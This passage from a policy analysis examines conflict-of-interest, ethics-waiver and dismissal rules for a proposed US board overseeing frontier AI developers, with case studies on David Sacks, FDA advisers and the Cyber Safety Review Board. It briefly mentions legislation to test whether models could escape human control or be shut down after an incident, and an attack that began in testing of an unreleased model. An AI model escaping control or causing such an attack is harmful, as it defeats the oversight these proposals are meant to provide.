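The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the official's finances, which requires a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss of any size. OGE exempts small holdings in publicly traded companies, but not in private ones. An official can work on a matter while owning up to $15,000 of shares in the companies that are parties to it. If the matter is a general rule, the limits are $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together.

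An official with a larger interest can ask for a waiver. The statute, which PocketLaw reproduces, lets whoever appointed the official grant one if the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. Part-time members of advisory committees can also get a waiver if their agency certifies that its need for their services "outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest", under the regulation in Chan Robles' *Individual Waivers*. The agency should consult OGE where practicable, but OGE cannot veto its decision.

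The second test could let a developer's engineer vote despite a very large stake. It is easier to argue that the government needs a particular expert when experts are scarce, and developers employ many of the experts in AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long used both tests for its advisers. A 2006 review, *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, describes the agency as regularly issuing such waivers.

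Section 207 of the same code restricts people who have left government. Former officials may never lobby the government for someone else on a matter involving specific parties if they worked on it personally and substantially. If other people handled such a matter under an official's responsibility during the official's last year, the ban lasts two years. Former senior officials may not lobby their old agency on any matter for one year, but this rule does not cover part-timers who worked fewer than 60 days in their final year.

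None of this stops a developer from hiring a former board member. Suppose a member helps to set a danger threshold in March and joins a developer in April. The threshold is a general rule, so the permanent ban doesn't cover it. If the member worked only 40 days that year, he or she could argue before the board in May for a higher threshold. Even a senior official under the one-year ban could spend the year telling colleagues at the developer how the board's staff think. The law also lets former officials supply purely scientific or technical information under procedures the agency accepts, and a developer's arguments about a test might often fit that description.

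### Experts and representatives

Most outside members of a part-time board would be classified as either "special government employees" or "representatives", which largely determines whether the ethics laws apply to them.

A special government employee does temporary work for the government, for up to 130 days in any 365-day period. The government appoints such people for their own judgment, much as it would hire a consultant. Section 208 applies to them in full. Unlike ordinary federal employees, they may continue to accept pay from a company while they serve, as a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) explains. OpenAI could therefore pay its engineer for days spent at board meetings.

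Representatives speak for outside groups, such as drug companies, farmers or labor unions. Because they are expected to be partial, the law does not treat them as government employees, and sections 207 and 208 do not apply to them. They normally don't have to file financial disclosure forms either.

Agencies have an incentive to classify advisers as representatives, because they then do not have to check the advisers' finances. In 2004, the Government Accountability Office found that the Departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior had appointed people as representatives even though they wanted independent advice from them.

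The status of members on Senator Warner's board would be open to dispute. The bill calls for "leading technical experts", which suggests that members would be special government employees, but a Commerce Secretary could argue that the affiliated members are there to speak for the industry. Congress could prevent this dispute by stating in the law that every voting member is a special government employee.

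The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 adds rules for the committee as a whole, and would cover an advisory board with outside members unless Congress exempted it. The act requires the membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, and requires arrangements to keep special interests from having inappropriate influence. Meetings must be open, with advance notice and minutes, unless a legal exception applies, such as for classified information or trade secrets.

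The balance rule is hard to enforce because judges disagree about whether a court can decide what balance means. But in 2020, a federal judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken the act, partly because all of its members came from law enforcement. An AI board made up only of developers' employees might lose a similar case, but a board with nine engineers and one consumer advocate probably wouldn't.

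The FDA's drug committees have traditionally included an industry representative who may speak but not vote, which is one way to use representatives without giving them power over the result. In April 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced that the agency would stop seating company employees as members where the law allowed. They could still attend meetings and present their views like anyone else.

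Members who speak for the public can have ties to industry too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined whether patient and consumer representatives at the FDA were active in groups partly funded by drug companies. They note that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to its scientists' conflicts of interest. An AI board would have the same problem if it filled a civil-society seat with someone from a nonprofit that depended on developers' donations.

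### One engineer and two votes

Developers often pay engineers partly in shares that vest over several years, so an employee who leaves early loses any that haven't vested. Suppose an engineer with $2 million of unvested shares in a private developer joins an advisory board as a special government employee.

The board first votes on whether that developer's new model is dangerous enough for the law to cover it. The developer is a named party, and its interests count as the engineer's own because it employs the engineer. The engineer has to stay out of both the discussion and the vote, and would have to even without the shares.

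The board then votes on a threshold for all developers. The engineer's position now depends on several steps:

1. The threshold is a particular matter, because it focuses on a handful of companies.
2. It probably has a direct and predictable effect on the developer, because a low threshold would bring its next model under the law. The board only gives advice, but OGE's rules do not require the effect to be immediate.
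3. OGE exempts an advisory committee member whose interest in a general rule comes from an outside job, as long as the rule would not affect the employer differently from the other companies in its class. The engineer's salary is therefore no obstacle.
4. The exemption excludes stock in the employer, so the shares are an obstacle. One could argue that nobody "owns" a share before it vests, but an ethics official would be taking a risk by accepting that, since the engineer gains from a higher share price either way.

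The engineer would have to sit out both votes or get a waiver for the second. But a colleague with a $600,000 salary and no shares could vote on the threshold without a waiver, which is odd when even $1 of private stock would require one.

The colleague would lose the exemption if the threshold singled out their employer, for example because only that company's next model was close to the proposed level. Someone on the board would have to notice this, and the colleague is the person most likely to know.

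| The engineer's status | Vote on own employer's model | Vote on a threshold for all developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Special government employee with a salary only | No | Usually yes |
| Special government employee with private shares | No | No, without a waiver |
| Special government employee with a waiver for general matters | No | Yes |
| Representative of the industry | Section 208 does not prevent it | Section 208 does not prevent it |

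In the last row, only the board's own policy, such as the one Warner's bill would require, would restrain the engineer. The exemption for outside jobs and the easier waiver apply only to advisory committees, so on a board that could make binding rules, even the colleague without shares would need a waiver under the stricter test.

### The Sacks waivers

The best-documented waivers in AI policy were granted to David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025. He was an unpaid special government employee and remained a partner in his investment firm, Craft Ventures. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) reports that he received two White House waivers in March 2025, one for AI and one for cryptocurrency.

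The crypto waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever. He could help write rules for the whole industry, but this wording did not allow him to work on a case about one company in which he had a stake. The White House evidently thought that section 208 could apply to industry-wide policy, since otherwise he would not have needed the waiver.

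Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets. The rest was hard to sell and made up less than 3.8% of Sacks's investments, so the White House judged it too small to affect his work. Its reasoning appears in a letter from Senator Warren to the Office of Government Ethics (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

A waiver that considers only what share of an official's wealth is at stake lets the richest officials keep the largest stakes. For someone with $1 million invested, 3.8% is $38,000. For someone with $1 billion, it is $38 million, and a policy that raised the value of that $38 million by 10% would earn them $3.8 million. The letter asked for the total value of his investments, which the public did not know.

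For AI, the dispute was mainly about which companies to count. The White House memo appeared online in June 2025, and Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his holdings in the companies that build foundational models and in giant cloud providers, such as xAI and Meta. The White House said he had sold or was selling over 99% of the holdings that might raise a conflict. But The New York Times counted 449 remaining stakes in companies with ties to AI. Sacks's filings listed 11 of these as AI interests and 438 as software or hardware companies, including 41 with "AI" in their names.

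Both counts could be right, because the White House counted holdings it thought might cause a conflict, while the newspaper counted any company that promoted AI products or services. Many of the 449 may be small, but the filings don't give their values. They also don't give the dates when he sold the others, so outsiders can't tell whether a policy raised the price before a sale.

Kathleen Clark, an ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents given to David Sacks "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance", according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She argued that they let him do things the criminal law would otherwise forbid, without a serious analysis of the public interest. In *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, Public Citizen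 called on him to resign.

Sacks replied that the job had cost him a lot of money because he had given up promising investments. He also said that OGE had approved the waivers, Michigan Public reports, but according to the crypto waiver, the White House only consulted OGE and made the decision itself. His supporters argued more broadly that an adviser who knows the industry well enough to be useful will usually have invested in it or worked for it. Fortune (2025) asked whether Washington can find competent advisers who have no conflicts of interest.

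This argument has some merit, but Sacks could have sold more of his shares and known just as much. The better defense is that he might have refused the job if he had been required to sell more. According to press reports that Warren's letter cites, the White House had scaled back the role because he did not want to leave Craft or become a full-time employee.

It is much harder to show that the stakes changed any decision. Sacks supported loosening export rules for AI chips and overriding state AI laws. Someone who has spent years investing in technology may well believe in these policies without owning any shares. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who opposed Sacks on AI, told NPR that he worried less about the conflicts than about Sacks's judgment. If Bannon is right, forcing Sacks to sell his stakes would have changed who profited but not what he decided.

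Waivers of this kind are uncommon. NOTUS counted only five officials who received one from the White House in Trump's second term. Earlier administrations also excused people from ethics rules, though sometimes from narrower ones. A White House chart (2023) shows that Biden official Aviva Aron-Dine was allowed to deal with a nonprofit that had employed her, but not on grants or contracts affecting its finances. Her waiver was from an ethics pledge, not section 208, and concerned a former employer rather than current investments.

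In September 2025, Warren and other Democrats asked whether Sacks had worked more than the 130 days he was allowed. A page from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) also promotes the SEER Act, a bill that would require OGE to agree before such a waiver took effect. This would give the decision to someone outside the White House but would not make it fully independent, because the president can remove OGE's director, as Trump did a month before the crypto waiver.

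Sacks left the post in March 2026, saying his time as a special government employee had ended. He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. He was therefore an outside adviser when he praised the shorter testing window in the executive order on frontier models in June.

### What studies of drug advisers found

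FDA advisory committees offer much better evidence, because their members vote in public on specific products and disclose many of their ties. Their votes also matter to the agency's decisions. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA acted in line with its advisers in most cases from 2010 to 2021 and leaned towards approval when it disagreed.

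Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, studied 221 meetings of 16 drug committees between 2001 and 2004. Lurie worked at Public Citizen, which had long campaigned against such conflicts. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, but only 1% of committee members had to step aside. When Lurie and his colleagues recalculated the votes on particular drugs without the people who had conflicts, the result was less favorable to the drug in most meetings, but the majority position never changed.

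This is partly reassuring, but the recalculation removes only a member's vote, not the influence of anything the member said beforehand. If an adviser with a conflict persuaded three colleagues, the study counts those three votes as unaffected.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analyzed a larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members from 1997 to 2011. She compared members who had financial ties with those who had none, and distinguished between different kinds of ties.

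| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the company's product, compared with no ties | Chance of a favorable vote, if it would otherwise be 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To the company and its competitors | 1.16 times (could easily be chance) | 54% |
| Only to the company | 1.49 times | 60% |
| Sat on an advisory board for that company alone | 4.97 times | 83% |

An engineer employed by an AI developer has a tie to one company, the kind of tie associated with bias in the study. The ties of a professor with small grants from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI seem closer to those in the first row of the table. A rule that treats all ties alike might therefore exclude the professor for little benefit.

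These are correlations, however. A company may choose a doctor for its advisory board because the doctor already likes its drug, in which case removing the tie would not change the vote. This could explain part of the very high figure in the last row. On the other hand, none of the voters were employees of the company, and an employee with millions in shares has much more to lose than a doctor who occasionally advises it.

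The two studies are fairly consistent with each other. The hypothetical board of 15 has 5 affiliated members. If their ties raised each one's chance of voting with the industry from 50% to 60%, the industry would gain half a vote on average. If they raised it to 83%, the industry would gain between one and two votes. A bias of that size would change a close vote but not a lopsided one.

### Why the revolving door can work both ways

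A person with no shares may still want a job in the industry. Studies of this influence point in different directions.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the SEC, the stock market regulator, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. On the whole, lawyers who later joined law firms that defend such clients had stronger results. They recovered more of the losses, for example, and were more likely to pursue the chief executive. Their results should have been weaker if lawyers went easy on defendants to please future employers. The study found some signs of leniency in smaller groups, including lawyers based in Washington.

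Many patent examiners later join the law firms that apply for patents. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted around 15% more patents to firms that later hired them. Applications reach examiners within a technical unit more or less at random, so Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how different examiners treated the same firm. Examiners also favored other firms that were plausible employers, especially when those firms were hiring. The extra patents tended to be of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

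One likely reason for the difference is that the future employers have different interests. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC needs someone who is good at these cases, and an SEC lawyer can show that by winning them. The firm isn't the defendant, so it loses little when the lawyer is tough, and it may even gain, since aggressive enforcement brings it clients. A patent firm also wants skilled people, but it benefits directly each time an examiner grants one of its applications.

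Visibility probably matters too. Many people scrutinize the public result of a big fraud case, but a patent examiner makes many small decisions, and nobody is likely to notice one generous patent.

A study of credit ratings supports the first explanation. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia looked at analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before moving, the analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers but not to the other companies they covered.

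A government AI tester would have some of both incentives. Developers hire people who are good at finding dangerous behavior, so a tester could build a reputation by exposing it in their models. But the patent office is the more worrying comparison, because the largest developers number only about five, and a tester may well hope to join the company whose model he or she is testing. Much of the work would also be secret, so other employers might never hear about an excellent result.

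A board could give testers somewhat more reason to do good work by publishing their names with their reports once secrecy allowed, so that the work built their reputations widely. Repeating a sample of tests, as in the Gujarat experiment, would expose a tester who was lenient toward one company.

### What each tool can stop

Ethics rules work on different parts of the problem, so a board would need several of them.

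Disclosure is the least demanding conflict-of-interest rule and may be the weakest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. They suggested about $20 on average when this incentive was secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it. The average guess also rose slightly, from about $17 to $18. Disclosure seems to have made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough. Board members might do better because they know more than the people in the experiment and would meet the same adviser again. Journalists and Congress also need disclosure to check whether the other rules are working.

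Recusal suits a vote on one company's model much better than a rule for the whole industry, as Warner's board illustrates.

Divestment goes further, because a member who has sold every share gains nothing when the price rises. It can't remove the hope of a future job or loyalty to former colleagues. Unvested shares are harder to deal with because they can't be sold. A developer could let a departing engineer keep them, but the engineer would then owe the developer a favor. OGE's rules already treat some special payments of more than $10,000 as a conflict, and bar the recipient for two years from matters in which the former employer is a party.

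A blind trust puts an official's investments under an independent manager, who can trade them without telling the official. This works for a varied portfolio once the manager has sold the original shares. It would do little for an official who used to work at OpenAI and whose wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, because the official knows those shares went into the trust and may have good reason to think it still holds them.

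| Tool | What it can stop | What it cannot stop | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Secret ties | A biased vote by someone who has disclosed | Some loss of privacy |
| Recusal | A vote on one's own employer or investment | Informal influence; most votes on general rules, if the board reads its policy narrowly | Lost expertise |
| Divestment | Profit from a rise in the share price | Hopes of a future job; loyalty | Candidates who would lose large sums |
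| Blind trust | Trading or voting on the basis of current holdings | Bias towards shares the official knows are still there | Fees and supervision |
| Cooling-off period | An immediate move to a company one has overseen | A promise of a job after the period ends | Candidates who need to return to the industry |
| Ban on current employees | A vote by someone a developer pays | Influence through grants, friends or past employment | The newest knowledge |

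#### The candidates a rule would lose

Strict rules can also drive away people whom a board needs. The engineer with $2 million of unvested shares would have to give them up and take a pay cut to leave a developer for a full-time board. A public-spirited engineer might accept that, but a board that relied on such people would have far fewer candidates. The tax code offers some help with vested shares, because full-time officials who must sell them can usually postpone the tax on their gains by reinvesting in approved assets. Special government employees do not get this benefit, but Congress could extend it to part-time board members.

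The FDA's experience suggests that the loss of expertise is real but hard to measure. In 2007, Congress made the agency reduce its use of conflict-of-interest waivers for advisers every year. The FDA complained of trouble filling its committees, and Congress dropped the limit in 2012. A 2007 consultants' study for the FDA found that advisers who needed waivers tended to have more expertise, by measures such as publications, than those who did not. That doesn't prove that committees without them gave worse advice.

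A ban can also remove the wrong people. In 2017, the Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, supposedly to keep the committees independent. The policy removed many academics but left industry scientists eligible. Courts ruled against it in 2020, and the agency dropped it. An AI board could repeat the mistake if it barred professors who had received government grants to study AI safety but accepted consultants who had just left an AI developer.

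Waiting periods are expensive if the government pays for them, but people may refuse the job if it doesn't. Suppose a testing center loses 20 people a year and pays each one $195,000, about the top of the ordinary federal scale, to stay out of the industry for a year. That would cost $3.9 million a year, more than a third of CAISI's appropriation. If the wait applied only to the 5 people who had led tests of a particular developer's model, and only to jobs at that developer, the cost would be at most $975,000, and some of them would take jobs elsewhere instead of waiting.

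## Where the board sits and who can dismiss its members

Conflict-of-interest rules limit a company's influence over board members, but not the president's. If the president can dismiss the members, a developer that can't persuade the board can lobby the White House instead. How much this matters depends on which department houses the board, what the board can order, and a constitutional ruling from June 2026.

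### Two kinds of independence

Independence from industry and independence from the president are different, and a measure that helps with one can weaken the other.

Suppose Congress gives the board's five members seven-year terms that no president can cut short. If the first president appoints five people friendly to the developers, the next president can't remove them. If Congress instead lets presidents dismiss members at will, the next president can replace all five, but a developer can also get rid of a strict member by persuading only the president.

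Funding involves a similar trade-off. A fee on developers, like the one that funds the accounting board, would protect the AI board from a White House that wanted to cut its budget, but it would also give developers a reason to fight over the amount every year.

A ban on outside jobs can make board members less independent of the president. A full-time member with no other income has little reason to please a company but may be afraid of losing the job. A tenured professor who serves two days a month has little to lose by annoying the president.

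Herr (2024) testified to the Senate that an earlier cybersecurity board should be free of conflicts of interest from both industry and government. Few of the 2026 proposals address both kinds of conflict.

### Six possible hosts

| Host | Technical staff | Powers over AI developers today | Secrecy | Closeness to industry | Exposure to the White House |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST | Strong on measurement; small AI team | Almost none | Better suited to open work | Writes voluntary standards with companies | White House removed CAISI's director after four days |
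| Separate Commerce office | Would have to hire | Export controls, through another bureau | Used to handling trade secrets | Department promotes American business | Secretary serves at will |
| Energy Department | Weapons scientists and supercomputers | Few | Strong | Works with developers and offers land for data centers | Secretary serves at will |
| Homeland Security | Cyber defenders, after deep cuts | Few; relies on cooperation | Fairly strong | Works closely with infrastructure and security companies | Ended its advisory boards in January 2025 |
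| NSA | Very strong on cyber, less so on biology | Few | Very strong, but publishes little | Works with technology companies on security | Trump fired its director in April 2025 |
| Independent commission | None at first | None until Congress grants them | Would need its own secure facilities | Depends on who is appointed | Probably full if it can give orders |

NIST's main advantage is that companies are used to working with it, but they may trust it less if cooperation becomes compulsory. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have sent audit results to CAISI, NIST's AI center, and fined developers up to $1 million a day for breaking the audit rules. NetChoice, a tech industry group that generally supported the effort, told Roll Call (2026) that the audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk.

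NIST has some experience with investigations, although it isn't a regulator. Under a 2002 law that Congress passed after the World Trade Center collapsed, it can study major building failures and demand evidence. It has used that law to investigate the 2021 collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida. NIST can't punish anyone for what it finds. Congress could give an AI board at NIST similar investigative powers without making NIST responsible for enforcement.

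A separate Commerce office, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, could have enforcement powers from the start and would not affect NIST's relationships. But it would need to hire its own experts or borrow NIST's.

#### The Energy Department

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department for their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would work like this:

1. The Energy Secretary would have 90 days to set up an Advanced AI Evaluation Program.
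2. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part, and hand over code, training data and model weights on request.
3. A developer that refused could not release its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.
4. The program would run tests, some of them classified, and look for signs that a model could escape human control.
5. Within 360 days, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.
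6. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill makes participation a condition of release, but it doesn't set a score that a model has to reach. Officials could find a serious danger and still need another law to stop the release.

The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories are a good reason to put the board there. They employ nuclear weapons experts, run some of the world's fastest computers, and routinely handle classified information. The department's nuclear security agency has already worked with Anthropic on detecting dangerous nuclear questions.

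The department also wants AI companies to succeed. It has offered federal land for data centers, and in December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, to use AI in scientific research. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest until Congress broke it up in 1974, and its promotional half later became part of the Energy Department. Congress could reduce the conflict by having the laboratories run the tests and someone outside the department decide how to act on the results.

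#### Homeland Security and the NSA

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after an incident. The department would first have to consult Commerce and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

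The bill covers only systems that cost over $100 million to train. A system the company offers to others must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

Homeland Security's cyber agency, CISA, knows the hospitals and power companies that an AI attack might hit. But it lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Senators recently asked about further cuts when they questioned Trump's nominee to lead the agency, a security officer at the software company Palantir.

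Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would have Commerce write the rules and the NSA review models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that reviews would also cover a model's help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

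This gives the NSA much more power than Senator Warner's bill, under which the agency could only offer advice. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An administration that wanted every model released could give the NSA too few reviewers to meet the deadline.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. If it found that a model was unusually good at attacking a common type of server, it might want to use that ability before warning anyone. Its secrecy would make such a choice hard to detect.

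Congress could split the work among several agencies, as the June executive order already does. The order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software weaknesses, which it runs with CISA and the defense department, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). This gives each task to people who understand it, but it also lets the agencies blame one another if they miss a dangerous model.

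### Commerce and Nvidia

The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced AI chips, so its dealings with Nvidia provide some evidence of how it would oversee a powerful AI company.

In April 2025, Commerce told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restriction, and by July the government had promised to grant licenses. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25%.

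The dispute became much more heated in the autumn of 2026. On October 29, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed is a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China. Huang acknowledged an affair with the former executive and resigned on November 12. Lau and colleagues describe how Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied it directly.

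The allegations of spying and smuggling, even if true, don't show that anyone at Commerce knew of a violation and ignored it. Still, members of both parties have criticized how the administration policed chip sales to China, and they want investigations and stricter export controls.

The changes to the chip rules matter more to the choice of a host than the scandal does. The policy moved towards what Nvidia wanted after Nvidia lobbied for it, which meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. But Trump made some of the most important decisions himself, and *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, describes Huang as having been one of Trump's top advisers on AI policy. This looks more like influence over the president than over Commerce's staff. Moving the overseer to the Energy Department wouldn't fix that, because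 the Energy Secretary also works for the president.

Commerce has a conflict of interest under any president because it is supposed to help American companies sell abroad. An official who has been promoting a developer's exports may be reluctant to announce that its newest model is dangerous.

### What the Supreme Court decided

Congress used to give some boards for-cause protection, which meant the president could dismiss a member only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had this protection from its creation in 1914. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms.

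In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of neglect or misconduct. The firings left two commissioners, both Republicans, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* reports that members of at least eight independent agencies sued over similar removals.

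Slaughter won in the lower courts because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court had upheld the same FTC rule. On June 29, 2026, she lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. The majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), by Chief Justice John Roberts, makes roughly this argument:

1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person, the president.
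2. The president can't enforce every law alone, so other officials have to use some of this power for him.
3. He can be responsible for what they do only if he can dismiss them. The first Congress accepted this in 1789, and the Supreme Court confirmed it in 1926.
4. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them.
5. The president must therefore be able to dismiss its commissioners at will.

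In 1935, the Court had avoided this conclusion by treating the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts thought that description was no longer defensible, and the Court overruled what remained of the 1935 decision, except possibly for bodies with no executive power.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the Constitution's text and a long political tradition allow Congress to limit the reasons for dismissal. She wrote that the majority had given the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies*, 2026).

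If the president can dismiss the board's members, voters know whom to blame when the board approves a dangerous model. But they vote for president only every four years, and they can't blame the president for a decision they never hear about.

#### What the ruling leaves open

Roberts wrote that not every office created by Congress has executive power. He cited an older case that contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress legislate. Justice Clarence Thomas otherwise agreed with Roberts but didn't join this part of the opinion, so it had five votes.

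The table shows what this probably means for an AI board, though courts haven't decided every case in it.

| What the board would do | Could Congress limit dismissal to stated causes? |
| --- | --- |
| Suspend a model or write a binding danger threshold | Almost certainly not |
| Decide that a developer broke the law and fine it | Almost certainly not |
| Sue a developer | Almost certainly not |
| Recommend a threshold that an agency may ignore | Unclear |
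| Investigate an incident and publish a report | Possibly |

Congress may therefore have to choose between giving the board strong powers and protecting its members from dismissal. A board that could only request documents would look investigative, but a judge might decide that a board that went to court to enforce a subpoena was using executive power. The board could ask the Attorney General to go to court instead, but the Attorney General works for the president and could refuse.

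The Court also left room for an exception for the Federal Reserve because it resembles the national banks of the early republic, a history no AI board shares. On the same day, the Court decided a separate case about Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. It ruled narrowly that the administration had failed to let her argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. If for-cause protection survives for an investigative board, its members might also be entitled to a hearing before dismissal.

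The ruling doesn't change much for the single official in the FRONTIER Act. As Ballotpedia notes, the Court had already struck down protection from dismissal for the heads of two financial agencies in 2020 and 2021.

Congress could avoid this choice by dividing the work between two bodies. A board whose members are protected from dismissal would investigate and publish its findings, while an official whom the president can dismiss would decide what to do. The law could require the official to respond to the board publicly. The Transportation Secretary already has to tell the NTSB within 90 days whether the department will follow a recommendation, and explain any refusal.

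Even members of an investigative board can't count on being protected from dismissal. The law that created the NTSB's current structure limits the reasons for dismissing its members, but President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, after Russian hackers used software from SolarWinds to enter government networks. The board began work in 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security. It was modeled on the NTSB, investigating major cyberattacks and making recommendations.

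Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, the NSA, CISA and the FBI each had a seat on the Cyber Safety Review Board. CISA's director chose the private-sector members, and the first 15 members included employees of Google, Microsoft, Verizon and the security company Palo Alto Networks. The Washington Times (2024) said conflicts of interest would be hard to eliminate, because cyber experts often move between government and industry and the government buys from the top security companies.

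The department and the White House had a lot of influence over what the board studied. Biden's order had told it to start with the SolarWinds attack. Instead, its first two reviews dealt with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and a group of criminals who extorted well-known companies, according to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing. (Cybersecurity Dive mentions a board report on SolarWinds, but this seems to be a mistake.)

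In its third and toughest review, the board examined a 2023 attack in which Chinese hackers broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for senior American officials, including the Commerce Secretary. The board reported in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and had an inadequate security culture. It also found that Microsoft had published an inaccurate explanation of the attack and corrected it months later, only after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Heather Adkins, a Google executive and the board's deputy chair, did not take part in the review.

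This is good evidence that a board with industry members can criticize a powerful company, but weaker evidence for letting developers' employees vote on a danger threshold, because their companies' interests would align. Microsoft's competitors had little reason to protect it, and the government was both its customer and a victim of the attack.

In January 2025, a memo from the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended both the department's AI board and the cyber board. ExecutiveGov attributes the decision to cost-cutting and a new focus on national security. The cyber board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and never published a report on it. Barnabi reports in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that Warner and other senators later asked the department to bring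 the board back.

The department saw the risk of leaving the board without a statute and sent Congress a draft law (DHS, 2023), which Congress didn't pass. Under the draft, outside members would have served without pay, disclosed their finances and stayed out of any investigation in which their employer had a financial interest. Read strictly, the last rule would have kept a Google employee out of the Microsoft review, because a competitor can profit from a damaging report.

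### Two boards that Congress created by law

A statute would have made the cyber board harder to close, but it wouldn't have protected the members' jobs.

The National Science Board oversees the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. By law, the board's 24 outside members serve six-year terms, and a third of the terms end every two years. A president who waited for terms to expire would need about four years to replace more than half the board. In 2026, Trump fired all the members at once, according to PYMNTS.

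The National AI Advisory Committee has gone dormant more quietly. Congress provided for it in a law passed at the start of 2021, and the Commerce Department appointed the first members in 2022. They included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and employees of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. An administration can stop such a committee from working, even while the law remains in force, by appointing nobody and calling no meetings.

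### The November bill for a new review board

On November 18, after a series of technology outages, Representatives Morgan Luttrell (R-Texas) and Ritchie Torres (D-New York) introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. DiMolfetta (2026) links the bill to the outages in the headline of *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

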